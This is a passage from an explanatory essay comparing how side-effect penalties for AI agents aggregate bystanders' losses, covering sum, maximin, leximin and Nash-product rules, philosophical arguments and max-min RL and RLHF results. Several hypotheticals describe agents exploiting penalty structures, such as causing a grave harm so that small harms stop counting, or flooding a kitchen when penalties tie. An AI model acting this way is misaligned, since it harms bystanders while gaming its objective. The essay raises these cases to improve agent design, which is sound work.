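The fifth colleague's access therefore depends on the value of α₂ rather than on a principle of fairness. Suppose there were 50 colleagues and only one could not reach the second place. At α₂ = 25, serving that person would be worth half a step, and the agent would leave them out again. The designer could raise α₂ further, but the agent would then sacrifice more for everybody's convenience, including that of people who already have access. A separate, higher coefficient for the excluded person would work if the designer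 knew in advance who that was.

### What speaks for the sum

The sum satisfies the Pareto principle and counts every loss, however small, even when someone else is worse off. Under maximin, by contrast, C could fall from 20 to 9 without affecting the score, as long as D stayed at 8. The designer also doesn't need to know who is worst off to use the sum, only how the sizes of people's gains and losses compare.

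The sum is also easy to train on. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent gets the same result whether it averages over uncertain outcomes before or after combining people's losses. Losses that occur along the way can go straight into the reward for each step.

Alamdari and colleagues also proved that an agent trained on the average has no incentive to put off finishing forever if there is no discounting, every step reduces the agent's total reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Never finishing would then reduce the total reward without limit, which is worse than any finite penalty at the end.

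### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known theoretical argument for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries follow expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex-ante Pareto* principle.

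The important axiom of expected utility theory here is *independence*. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better.

The conclusion, as Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, puts it, is that the moral observer's utility function is affine in the individuals' functions. In other words, it is a weighted sum plus a constant:

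W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant

The main idea of the proof is short:

1. Describe each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the n people. By ex-ante Pareto, two lotteries with the same list are equally good, so W depends only on the list.
2. Toss a coin between two lotteries. By the first premise, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give them.
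3. By the second premise, the moral value of the coin toss is also halfway between the values of the two lotteries.
4. W therefore takes the midpoint of any two lists to the midpoint of their values, and the same holds for any other probabilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

A rule that gives weight to inequality must violate one of the premises. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between 4 points each for two people and a gamble that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, with equal chances. Both people expect 5 from the gamble, so it is better under ex-ante Pareto. An agent that applies maximin to final outcomes chooses the safe option and violates that principle. An agent that applies maximin to expected levels violates independence, because each possible result of the gamble scores 0, yet a coin toss between them scores 5.

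Critics have attacked both premises. Those who care about how people actually end up reject ex-ante Pareto because the gamble is certain to leave someone with nothing. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to society. He argued that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin is better than giving it to one of them outright, because the coin gives both a fair chance.

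Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to utilitarianism. The theorem adds up utilities that represent people's choices under risk, and Sen doubts that these utilities measure well-being. Suppose the levels in the four plans measure well-being, but each bystander's utility is the square root of their level. The theorem then supports adding the square roots, which favors Plan 4 instead of Plan 1.

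The theorem doesn't fix the weights either, so the designer still has to compare people's units. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) generalizes it to cases where individuals and society cannot rank every pair of options. The result is a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, much like the range of conversion rates that left Plans 1 and 4 unranked.

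### Thousands of delays and one injury

The sum is hardest to accept when many tiny losses outweigh one severe loss. Suppose a delivery robot is blocking a passage in a railway station. If it reverses immediately, it will crush one person's hand, a loss of 1,000. If it waits until that person is clear, it will delay 10,000 commuters by a minute, a loss of 0.2 each. The delays add up to 2,000, so an agent trained on the sum reverses. It would wait if there were fewer than 5,000 commuters.

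Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* contains a similar case, which Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. (Bertram doubts, half in jest, that most people would agree.)

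According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so no viewer can add other viewers' disappointment to their own. At the station, this approach compares one commuter's loss of 0.2 with the injured person's loss of 1,000, so the robot waits even if there are a million commuters.

Comparing people one at a time works badly when the losses are almost equal. The encyclopedia gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the largest individual complaint, so under this method the million would suffer instead. Similarly, a robot trained on minimax loss would crush 500 hands at a loss of 999 each to avoid crushing one hand at a loss of 1,000.

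### Norcross's defense of adding

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Hardly anyone thinks that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches, so some number of headaches is worse than the sprain. Some number of sprains is in turn worse than one broken ankle, and so on through graver harms until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "better than" is transitive, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either reject transitivity or identify a step at which no number of the lesser harm would outweigh the greater one.

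Norcross also argues that most people already accept such exchanges. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the benefit of higher limits is convenience. Yet most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one. Norcross considers several possible differences between the two cases, including that nobody can identify the victims of higher limits and that drivers accept the risk. He replies that the victims include children who had no say and people who die from the extra pollution.

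Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes a similar argument from risk. One death is better than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. People reasonably take risks of that size to get rid of a headache, so one death is also better than five million headaches.

These arguments matter for robots because every trip carries some risk of injury. If no amount of avoided delay could justify any chance of a crushed hand, the robot would have to stay in its depot. So the designer has to set some rate of exchange between delay and risk. But Norcross's argument doesn't show that the rate in the station example is right. If a crushed hand is really a loss of 100,000, the robot should wait even under the sum rule.

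### Counting only relevant claims

Many philosophers want to add up some losses but not others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends *Aggregate Relevant Claims*. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The best choice satisfies the greatest strength-weighted sum of relevant claims.

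Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is relevant by asking whether its holder could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's competing claim. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own resources to prevent it instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% gave both of these answers, and 4.9% said that enough headaches could outweigh a death. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they were probably unrepresentative even of those groups.

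Voorhoeve notes that under standard versions of the Priority View, which gives extra weight to the badly off, it takes more headaches to outweigh a death than under the plain sum, but enough headaches still outweigh it.

In the station, no commuter may let a stranger's hand be crushed to save a minute, so the 10,000 delays don't count and the robot waits. A delay would count if the robot were blocking a paramedic on the way to a cardiac arrest. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about health care, where a common cold occasionally leads to a life-threatening infection, so in a large population some people with minor ailments have relevant claims. If the designer assigns each commuter the average loss of 0.2, the penalty won't reflect the few for whom a minute matters a great deal.

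### Turning the boat around

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, raises probably the most serious problem for using this view in a penalty. A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from a mild impairment or ten people from a severe one. Suppose that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and that mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. The crew heads for the 100, then learns that this group also includes someone who is dying. If the strongest claim in either group sets the standard of relevance, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The crew must then turn around and save the ten, even though the only change is that the other group includes one more person to save.

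The same reversal can occur in a side-effect penalty. Suppose a loss counts only if it is at least 5% of the largest loss under any available plan.

| | Losses | Counted loss at first | Counted loss once Plan X also injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 100 people lose 2 each | 200 | 100 |
| Plan Y | 10 people lose 15 each | **150** | 150 |

At first every loss counts, and the agent chooses Plan Y. If Plan X also causes one more person a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 5 and the losses of 2 no longer count. This added harm makes the agent switch to Plan X. A trained agent might even learn to cause a grave harm so that many small ones stop counting.

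Tomlin examines other ways of setting the standard and finds that each has unacceptable results in some mixed case. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, is more optimistic, but shows that every view of this kind violates *weak additivity*. This principle requires that when two choices are merged into one, the two winning options together still beat the two losing ones. In Hart's example, saving five limbs takes priority over saving one life, and saving a thousand fingers takes priority over preventing a hundred cases of paraplegia. Yet when the two choices are merged, saving the life and preventing the paraplegia should take priority.

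Hart argues that this isn't fatal, since value often depends on combinations, as with a pair of bookends. For an AI agent, though, the outcome can then depend on whether the designer evaluates each corridor separately or the whole building at once. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) defends limited aggregation against a related objection about series of decisions by rejecting the principles that link one decision to the next. Under the sum rule, evaluating decisions separately gives the same ranking as evaluating them jointly, provided their effects are independent.

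### Testing for concentrated harm

A designer who uses the sum can at least check who bears the losses. The first step is to record each person's loss separately, because an average hides how the losses are distributed. In the key-storage experiment, the policy that serves 80% of colleagues shuts out the same person every time. A table with one row per colleague would show this, but the percentage doesn't. In their workshop experiment, Alamdari and colleagues plotted each agent's reward beside the average, which showed that the first agent was the one who lost out when the average fell.

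A useful summary is the share of the total loss that falls on the most harmed person:

| | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | D's loss | Total loss | Share of the most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 33% |
| Plan 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 33% |

With four bystanders, the share can't fall below 25%. A high share is a warning only if the loss is large, since a single trivial loss also gives a share of 100%. A low share doesn't prove that a plan is fair. Plan 2 has the lowest share, but it takes half of what D had.

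Tests also need to track each person's losses across episodes. Suppose the robot works for twelve evenings, everyone recovers overnight, and each evening one person loses 14. If C loses every time, C's total loss is 168. If A, B and C take turns, each loses 56. In both cases, the losses sum to 168 and one person bears 100% of each evening's loss. Only the cumulative shares differ, because C bears 100% of the total loss in the first case and each person bears 33% in the second.

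Even five evenings of testing can be informative. If each of four bystanders were equally likely to be the most harmed on any evening, independently of the other evenings, the probability that the same person was harmed most on all five would be 1 in 256. When one person is harmed most every time, the tester can swap the bystanders' rooms or schedules and run the agent again. The cause is the layout if the loss stays with the room, whoever is in it, and C's value function or the weight the designer gave it if the loss follows C.

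## Protecting the worst-off bystander

Under maximin, C's fall from 7 to 6 changes the score if C is worst off, and A's fall from 20 to 19 doesn't change it at all. Alamdari and colleagues propose a reward of this kind for cases in which the designer can tell the affected people apart. At its last step, the agent receives:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · (the lowest αᵢ · uᵢ(s′) among all persons i)

Here uᵢ is again person i's expected value over their possible goals. Alamdari and colleagues report no experiment with this reward. The doll experiment instead took the lowest value from a single list.

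Each person's caring coefficient αᵢ multiplies their value before the minimum is taken, so it can have the opposite of its intended effect. Under Plan 4, D has 7 and A and B have 15. If the designer triples D's coefficient to protect D, D's 7 counts as 21, A and B become the lowest at 15, and the agent stops attending to D. A coefficient of 0 is worse, because if everyone else's score is positive, the minimum stays at 0 whatever the agent does, and the agent ignores everyone. Raising a coefficient does protect a person whose values are negative, as in gridworlds where each step gives a reward of −1. The examples below use a simpler approach, with all values on a common scale and one coefficient outside the minimum.

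The penalty then depends only on whoever is lowest, so maximin doesn't always spread harm. Suppose the robot can choose any plan between Plan 4 and Plan 1, moving a fraction t of its mess into C's space. D's level is 7 + t and C's is 16 − 10t. The sum rule chose t = 1. Maximin chooses t = 0.82, which lowers C from 16 to about 7.8 in order to raise D from 7 to the same level.

### A worst-off person the agent cannot help

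Suppose a fifth bystander, E, is in hospital and gets nothing from the kitchen, so E's value is 0 whatever the robot does. The table also includes Plan 6, in which the robot floods the kitchen.

| | Levels of A–D, lowest first | Lowest level without E | Lowest level with E | Leximin's order with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6, 8, 20, 20 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Plan 2 | 4, 16, 16, 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
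| Plan 3 | 8, 14, 14, 14 | **8** | 0 | **1** |
| Plan 4 | 7, 15, 15, 16 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan 6 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Maximin ranks the plans 3, 4, 1, 2, 6 without E, but all five tie when E is included. The agent then chooses by its own reward alone, so the robot will flood the kitchen if that saves it one step. Raising the caring coefficient doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty that is the same for every plan.

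A constant F can also stop the agent from finishing. If the robot loses 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its total discounted loss from working forever is 100. If E's value is −200, the robot does better by never reaching the last step, even though the delay doesn't help E.

The designer could leave out anyone the agent cannot affect, but would have to know in advance who they are. Leximin solves the problem without requiring that knowledge.

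### Leximin as a procedure

Leximin sorts each plan's levels from lowest to highest and keeps the plans whose lowest level is highest. If several remain, it compares the next level in their lists, and so on. Plans with identical sorted lists are equally good.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines leximin in this way for a predictor that serves several groups, and notes that the procedure can use either the groups' utilities or their relative improvements. Different people can hold the same rank under different plans. For example, the worst-off person is C under Plan 1 and D under the other three original plans.

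Without E, no two of the five plans tie at the lowest level, so leximin orders them as maximin does. With E, every plan ties at 0, so leximin compares the second-lowest levels and again ranks Plan 3 first. Adding any number of unaffected people leaves the leximin ranking unchanged, because adding the same level to two lists never changes which list has the higher level where they first differ.

However, the ties have to be exact. If E's value were 0.01 higher under Plan 1 than under the others, leximin would choose Plan 1, and C would lose 14. The outputs of learned value functions are almost never exactly equal, so in practice leximin often behaves like maximin. Treating close values as tied can make the ranking circular. Suppose levels within 1 of each other count as equal, and the first plan gives two people 8 and 10, the second gives them 7.2 and 12, and the third gives them 6.4 and 14.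 The second plan then beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Leximin also produces a ranking instead of a number, so the designer can't simply multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the agent's reward.

### A tenth of a point for D

Leximin shares maximin's other weakness of letting a tiny gain for the worst-off bystander outweigh much larger losses to the others. Suppose Plan 3 leaves A, B, C and D at 14, 14, 14 and 8, while Plan 7 leaves them at 9, 9, 9 and 8.1. Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 7 takes 15 points in total from A, B and C, which is 150 times the 0.1 that D gains. Maximin still ranks Plan 7 higher, because 8.1 is more than 8. Leximin does too, because it compares the higher levels only when the lowest levels are tied.

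Capping each value at its baseline prevents this exchange, because D started at 8 and the extra tenth no longer counts. The cap wouldn't prevent an exchange that raised D from 7 to 7.1.

The exchange follows from a principle that can look attractive when stated generally. Amartya Sen compared maximin with the sum rule in 1974 and used a *weak equity axiom* to separate them. Suppose one person is worse off than another whenever the two have the same income. Under the axiom, we must give the first person more than the second when we divide a fixed total of income.

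For example, suppose A and D share ten hours of kitchen time a week. With h hours, A reaches a level of 2√h, and D, who has an injured hand, reaches √h. The sum is highest when A gets eight hours and D gets two, because A benefits more from the same amount of time. This puts A at 5.7 and D at 1.4. Maximin gives D eight hours and A two, which puts both at 2.8. The axiom rules out the first division, and many people would agree that D's injury is a poor reason to give D less time.

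The economist Peter Hammond proposed a stronger axiom. If D is worse off than A under both of two plans, and everyone else is equally well off under either, then the plan that is better for D is better overall, however small D's gain or large A's loss. Together with anonymity and the Pareto principle, this axiom implies leximin. Applied three times, it also justifies the exchange in Plan 7, with A, then B, then C each giving up 5 points to raise D by a thirtieth of a point. A designer who rejects Plan 7 therefore has to reject Hammond's axiom, but can keep Sen's, which determines who should get more of a fixed total and doesn't imply that any gain to the worse-off justifies any loss.

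### Leveling down

Whether priority for the worst-off means dragging everyone else down, as critics sometimes object, depends on the rule. Suppose the robot follows Plan 3 and then throws away enough of A's food to leave A at 9 instead of 14. Neither maximin nor leximin counts this as an improvement. D is still lowest at 8, so maximin gives the same score, while leximin rejects the change because the second-lowest level falls from 14 to 9.

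Maximin is still dangerous when it gives two actions the same penalty, because the agent's own reward then decides between them. If throwing the food away clears the worktop and saves a step, the agent will do so and A will lose the food.

A penalty can reward leveling down only if it counts inequality itself as bad. Suppose F is the total of all levels minus λ times the gap between the highest and the lowest. Plan 3 scores 50 − 6λ. Reducing everyone to 8 scores 32, which is higher if λ is more than 3. When one person is alone at the top, lowering that person raises the score if λ is more than 1. If λ is 1 or less, leveling down never raises the score, because it reduces the total by at least as much as it narrows the gap.

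Parfit's *leveling-down objection* applies to penalties of this kind. He argues that if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Egalitarians can reply that it would still be much worse overall. If the designer keeps λ at 1 or below, the penalty also treats leveling down as worse overall.

Temkin goes further and questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He gives the example of a world in which the wicked fare better than saints. Many people think this is bad in one respect, even if no one would be better off in a world where people got what they deserved. If we can value desert even when it benefits no one, we can value equality in the same way.

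Even if Temkin is right about outcomes, it doesn't follow that a robot may destroy A's food. A would lose something and nobody would gain. A side-effect penalty is meant to prevent such losses.

### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's patients

Rawls recommends maximin only for some choices under uncertainty. He considers it reasonable in the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice, because they have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

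A robot in a shared kitchen rarely meets these conditions. Its designer can observe how often things go wrong, and A cares about the difference between 9 and 14. The third condition holds in some cases, such as D's severe allergy, and the argument for looking at the lowest level first is much stronger in those cases.

Rawls's worst-off person also differs from the one in the formula. He compares the prospects of broad social groups, such as unskilled workers, over whole lives. He measures these prospects by rights, income and opportunities, and puts equal basic liberties first. E would not count as worst off in his sense just for having the lowest number on a particular evening.

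In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other also has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argues that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off either way, and that most people would give it to the otherwise healthy patient. The example has the same structure as Plan 7.

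Rawls answered this type of criticism in 1974 by repeating that maximin was not meant for small-scale situations, such as a doctor deciding how to treat patients, which would presumably need other principles. Harsanyi considered this a defect because he thought basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved.

Rawls conceded that, under his own theory, it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that real institutions don't offer such choices, because the prospects of different groups tend to move together. This may be true of tax systems, but a trained agent searches a vast number of policies for the one with the highest score, and if any of them trades 15 points for a tenth of a point, the agent may find it.

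Harsanyi's objection is therefore stronger for side-effect penalties than for constitutions, and Rawls's restriction supports that conclusion. Maximin remains defensible when falling below some level would be a disaster and differences above that level matter little.

### Max-min reinforcement learning

Training on maximin is harder than training on a sum, because the lowest of several returns can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for agents that receive a separate reward for each objective. If each objective is a bystander's reward, the method maximizes the expected return of the worst-off bystander.

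They first write the problem as a linear program, in which both the goal and the constraints are linear:

1. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Objective k's return is the sum of d(s, a) · rₖ(s, a) over all states and actions.
2. Require these numbers to balance, so that visits to a state match the discounted arrivals from other states plus any starts there.
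3. Require every return to be at least c, and make c as large as possible.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same best value. Here, the dual problem is to find weights that add up to 1 and make the best achievable weighted return as low as possible. For any fixed weights, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The best achievable return is a convex function of the weights, so a downhill search over them can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

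Finding the right weights doesn't always give the right policy. In an example that Park and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions. The first gives two people 3 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 3, and the third gives each of them 1. The correct weights are 1/2 each, so the first two actions score 1.5 and the third scores 1. An ordinary agent may then choose the first action every time, which leaves one person with nothing. The maximin policy instead chooses at random between the first two actions, giving each person an expected 1.5 per step.

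To get this policy, Park and colleagues add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. The bonus makes the agent choose equally good actions equally often. With a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the agent in the example picks the third action about 0.3% of the time and divides the rest evenly between the other two.

The linear program requires full knowledge of the environment, so the researchers also developed a *model-free* algorithm, which learns from experience. It alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and adjusting the weights. To adjust the weights, it makes 20 copies of the network that estimates values, trains each briefly with slightly different weights, and fits a line to the results to find the downhill direction. This shifts weight toward objectives with low returns.

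Park and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks. In a maze of four rooms, the agent collected one item of the first type and three of the second. In a conservation task, it balanced sea otters against their prey. In the third task, it controlled the traffic lights at a junction where four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west. Each road's return fell as its cars waited longer.

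| Agent trained on | Maze: type 1, type 2 | Conservation: otters, prey | Traffic: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min method | 0.96, 2.88 | 27, 38 | −1,455 |
| Expected minimum (simpler method) | 0.64, 0.60 | 22, 29 | −1,837 |
| Average reward | 0.76, 2.56 | 4, 87 | −2,397 |

The trade-off is clearest in the conservation task, where the max-min agent raised the lowest return from 4 to 27 but lowered the total from 91 to 65, compared with the agent trained on the average. The maze result is weaker evidence about the rule, because a fully trained agent would collect everything under either rule, so the differences reflect how well each method learned. At the junction, the algorithm gave weights of 0.43 and 0.30 to the north and south roads and 0.15 and 0.12 to the east and west. The objectives in these tasks stand in for people, and none of the tasks includes an agent with its own job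 and a penalty for harming others.

### How fixation shows in training

The agent trained on the expected minimum did badly in the maze because its training signal was flat. All its estimates began at zero, so the lower of the two stayed at zero until the agent had collected both types of item. This rarely happened early in training, so the agent learned almost nothing from collecting only one type. A considerate penalty has the same problem when E's value is fixed. In a training log, F would stay constant while the other bystanders' levels rose and fell.

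When D is well below everyone else, F does vary, but its *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, depends only on D. Each update then improves D's level and gives the agent no incentive to protect A, B or C until one of them falls below D.

When two bystanders are almost equally badly off, the gradient switches between them. In the range between Plans 4 and 1, D is lowest when t is below 0.82, and raising t by 0.1 raises D's level by 0.1. Above 0.82, C is lowest, and lowering t by 0.1 raises C's level by 1. If each update moves t by 0.05 times the slope, t climbs in steps of 0.05 to 0.85, drops to 0.35 in a single update, and climbs again. C's level swings between 7.5 and 12.5, so the policy the designer deploys depends on when training stops. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow training.

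*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, addresses this problem. It reports that the 2024 method oscillated in small test problems and guarantees only that the average over its training steps approaches the solution. The 2024 method also needs a lot of memory for its 20 copies.

The new method treats training as a game between a learner that chooses the policy and an adversary that chooses the weights. An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on the worst-off objective and switch as soon as another became the worst off. Byeon and colleagues reward the adversary for spreading its weights and limit how far it can move them at once. If the returns don't change, the weight on objective k settles at a value proportional to exp(−Vₖ/τ), where Vₖ is the objective's return and τ sets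 how far the weights spread. With τ = 1, if C has 7.7 and D has 7.8, C gets about 52% of the weight and D about 48%. In the example with C and D, the two pressures balance at t = 0.61, where C has 9.9 and D has 7.6. The agent no longer swings back and forth, but D loses about 0.2.

They prove that the policy learned by their method, ERAM, itself converges, not just its average, in small problems where the agent can store a separate entry for each state and action. They offer no such proof for a variant called ARAM, which gives extra weight to objectives whose rewards tend to rise and fall with those of the worst-off one. The table shows the return of the worst-off road or lane in new traffic tests. Numbers closer to zero are better.

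| Method | Four roads | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | **−1,160** | **−2,696** | **−15,043** |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| Updates on the worst-off objective only | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Expected minimum | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

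The 2024 method beat the average reward in all three settings, but with uneven traffic it did worse than the two simpler methods it was supposed to improve on. ERAM also trained about three times as fast and used about 95% fewer parameters. For a new project, the 2024 paper is now more useful for its theory than for its algorithm.

### Language models trained for the worst-off group

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, and a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a single reward model can represent two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72%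 for the majority and 42% for the minority.

Their remedy first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining the models, and repeating. Each training step then scores the language model for every group and updates it using only the lowest-scoring group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 played the users and judged answers from a model with seven billion parameters. For one pair of groups, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 57.8% of the time by the majority's standards and 55.6% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward from a ten-to-one mixture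 of the two groups' preferences scored 56.0% and 45.0%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so even the minority's gap of about ten points represents roughly five answers.

The method also needs a common zero point for the groups, which can't be inferred from people's choices. Adding 10 to every reward for one group would leave the predicted choices the same but could change which group is worst off.

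Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found another weakness. When the worst-off group is small, its reward model has little data, so the language model is trained on an inaccurate estimate of what that group wants. Their alternative learns features common to all groups from everyone's choices and uses each group's own choices only to weight these features. They compared the methods on school mathematics problems, where the simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. Training with the true rewards reached 0.415.

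| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but separate reward models did better when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. On film reviews, shared features gave the minority a higher score at every minority size from 1% to 20%. This suggests that a designer with little data on bystander D can use what is known about the other bystanders, as long as D resembles them in relevant ways.

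Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data is enough. Part of the bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next, measured by how spread out each group's preferred answers are. Halving the gap therefore multiplies that part by 16. Near-ties, which make the gradient switch during training, also make it hard to tell which group is worst off.

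*APPA* (2026) keeps every group in each update, rather than focusing on only one as some earlier work does, but gives larger weights to groups with low past rewards. As a group's results improve, its weight falls and the focus moves to others.

Progress is also hard to judge from the lowest score alone. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines rewriting prompts to improve a model's results for its worst-off group. In a multilingual test of toxic-text detection, results for Amharic improved, but the lowest score did not reflect this because another language had taken last place. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that was worst off at the start. The same applies to bystanders when an agent moves from Plan 2 to Plan 1. The lowest level rises by only 2, from 4 to 6, although D, who was worst off under Plan 2, gains 4. C loses 10 and becomes the worst off.

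## Multiplying bystanders' values

Unlike maximin and leximin, the Nash product ranks Plan 7 below Plan 3. In Plan 7, A, B and C each give up 5 points so that D can gain a tenth of a point. With a disagreement point of zero, Plan 3 scores 21,952 and Plan 7 scores 9 × 9 × 9 × 8.1, or about 5,905. The product gives extra weight to people at low levels, but everyone's level still affects the score.

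### From bargaining to social welfare

The rule comes from a theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in several ways and asks which deal they should reach. Each person's utility is zero if they don't cooperate, and that outcome is the disagreement point. Nash requires the solution to meet three conditions:

- No available deal is better for both people.
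- If two people would choose a deal from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
- If the set of possible deals looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.

Only the deal with the highest product of gains meets all three. The proof has four steps:

1. The units of utility are arbitrary, so rescale them until the deal with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1.
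2. No available deal now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the deal (1, 1), would have a product above 1.
3. Enlarge the set of deals to a symmetrical one in which no total exceeds 2. By the first and third conditions, the solution for this larger set is (1, 1).
4. By the second condition, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

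In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

Nash assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without their consent. Side effects violate this assumption because the robot never asks C for permission, so the product needs a justification that doesn't depend on a deal. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura supplied one in 1979 with what economists now call the *Nash social welfare function*. It ranks a society's outcomes by multiplying people's gains from an *origin*, one of the worst states imaginable for everyone.

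### Equal percentages count equally

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the plan with the highest Nash product also has the highest value of:

ln(v₁ − d₁) + … + ln(vₙ − dₙ)

Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, a 25% fall in any bystander's value lowers this score by the same amount when the disagreement point is zero. A's fall from 20 to 15 counts the same as D's fall from 8 to 6, although A loses 5 points and D loses 2.

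Multiplying the values penalizes harm more heavily as it becomes more concentrated on one person. When the robot can choose any mixture of Plans 4 and 1, the sum leaves C at 6 and maximin leaves C at about 7.8. The Nash product selects a mixture about 27% of the way from Plan 4 to Plan 1, which leaves C at 13.3.

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, illustrates the compromise with people who share a radio in a fitness room. Each likes exactly one of five stations. Under the sum rule, the most popular station plays all the time, and under maximin, every station plays a fifth of the time. Under the Nash product, each station plays for a share of the time proportional to its number of fans.

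Moulin doesn't recommend this compromise in every case. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin finds it compelling to save the boat with the most people instead of drawing lots. If the stations carry news from people's hometowns, so that listening meets a need, equal time makes more sense. The case for the product is strongest when the losses are inconveniences and nobody can compare one person's with another's.

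### Why separate rescaling changes nothing

Suppose a designer multiplies bystander i's values by a positive number aᵢ and adds a constant cᵢ. The disagreement point changes in the same way, so i's factor in the product becomes:

(aᵢvᵢ + cᵢ) − (aᵢdᵢ + cᵢ) = aᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ)

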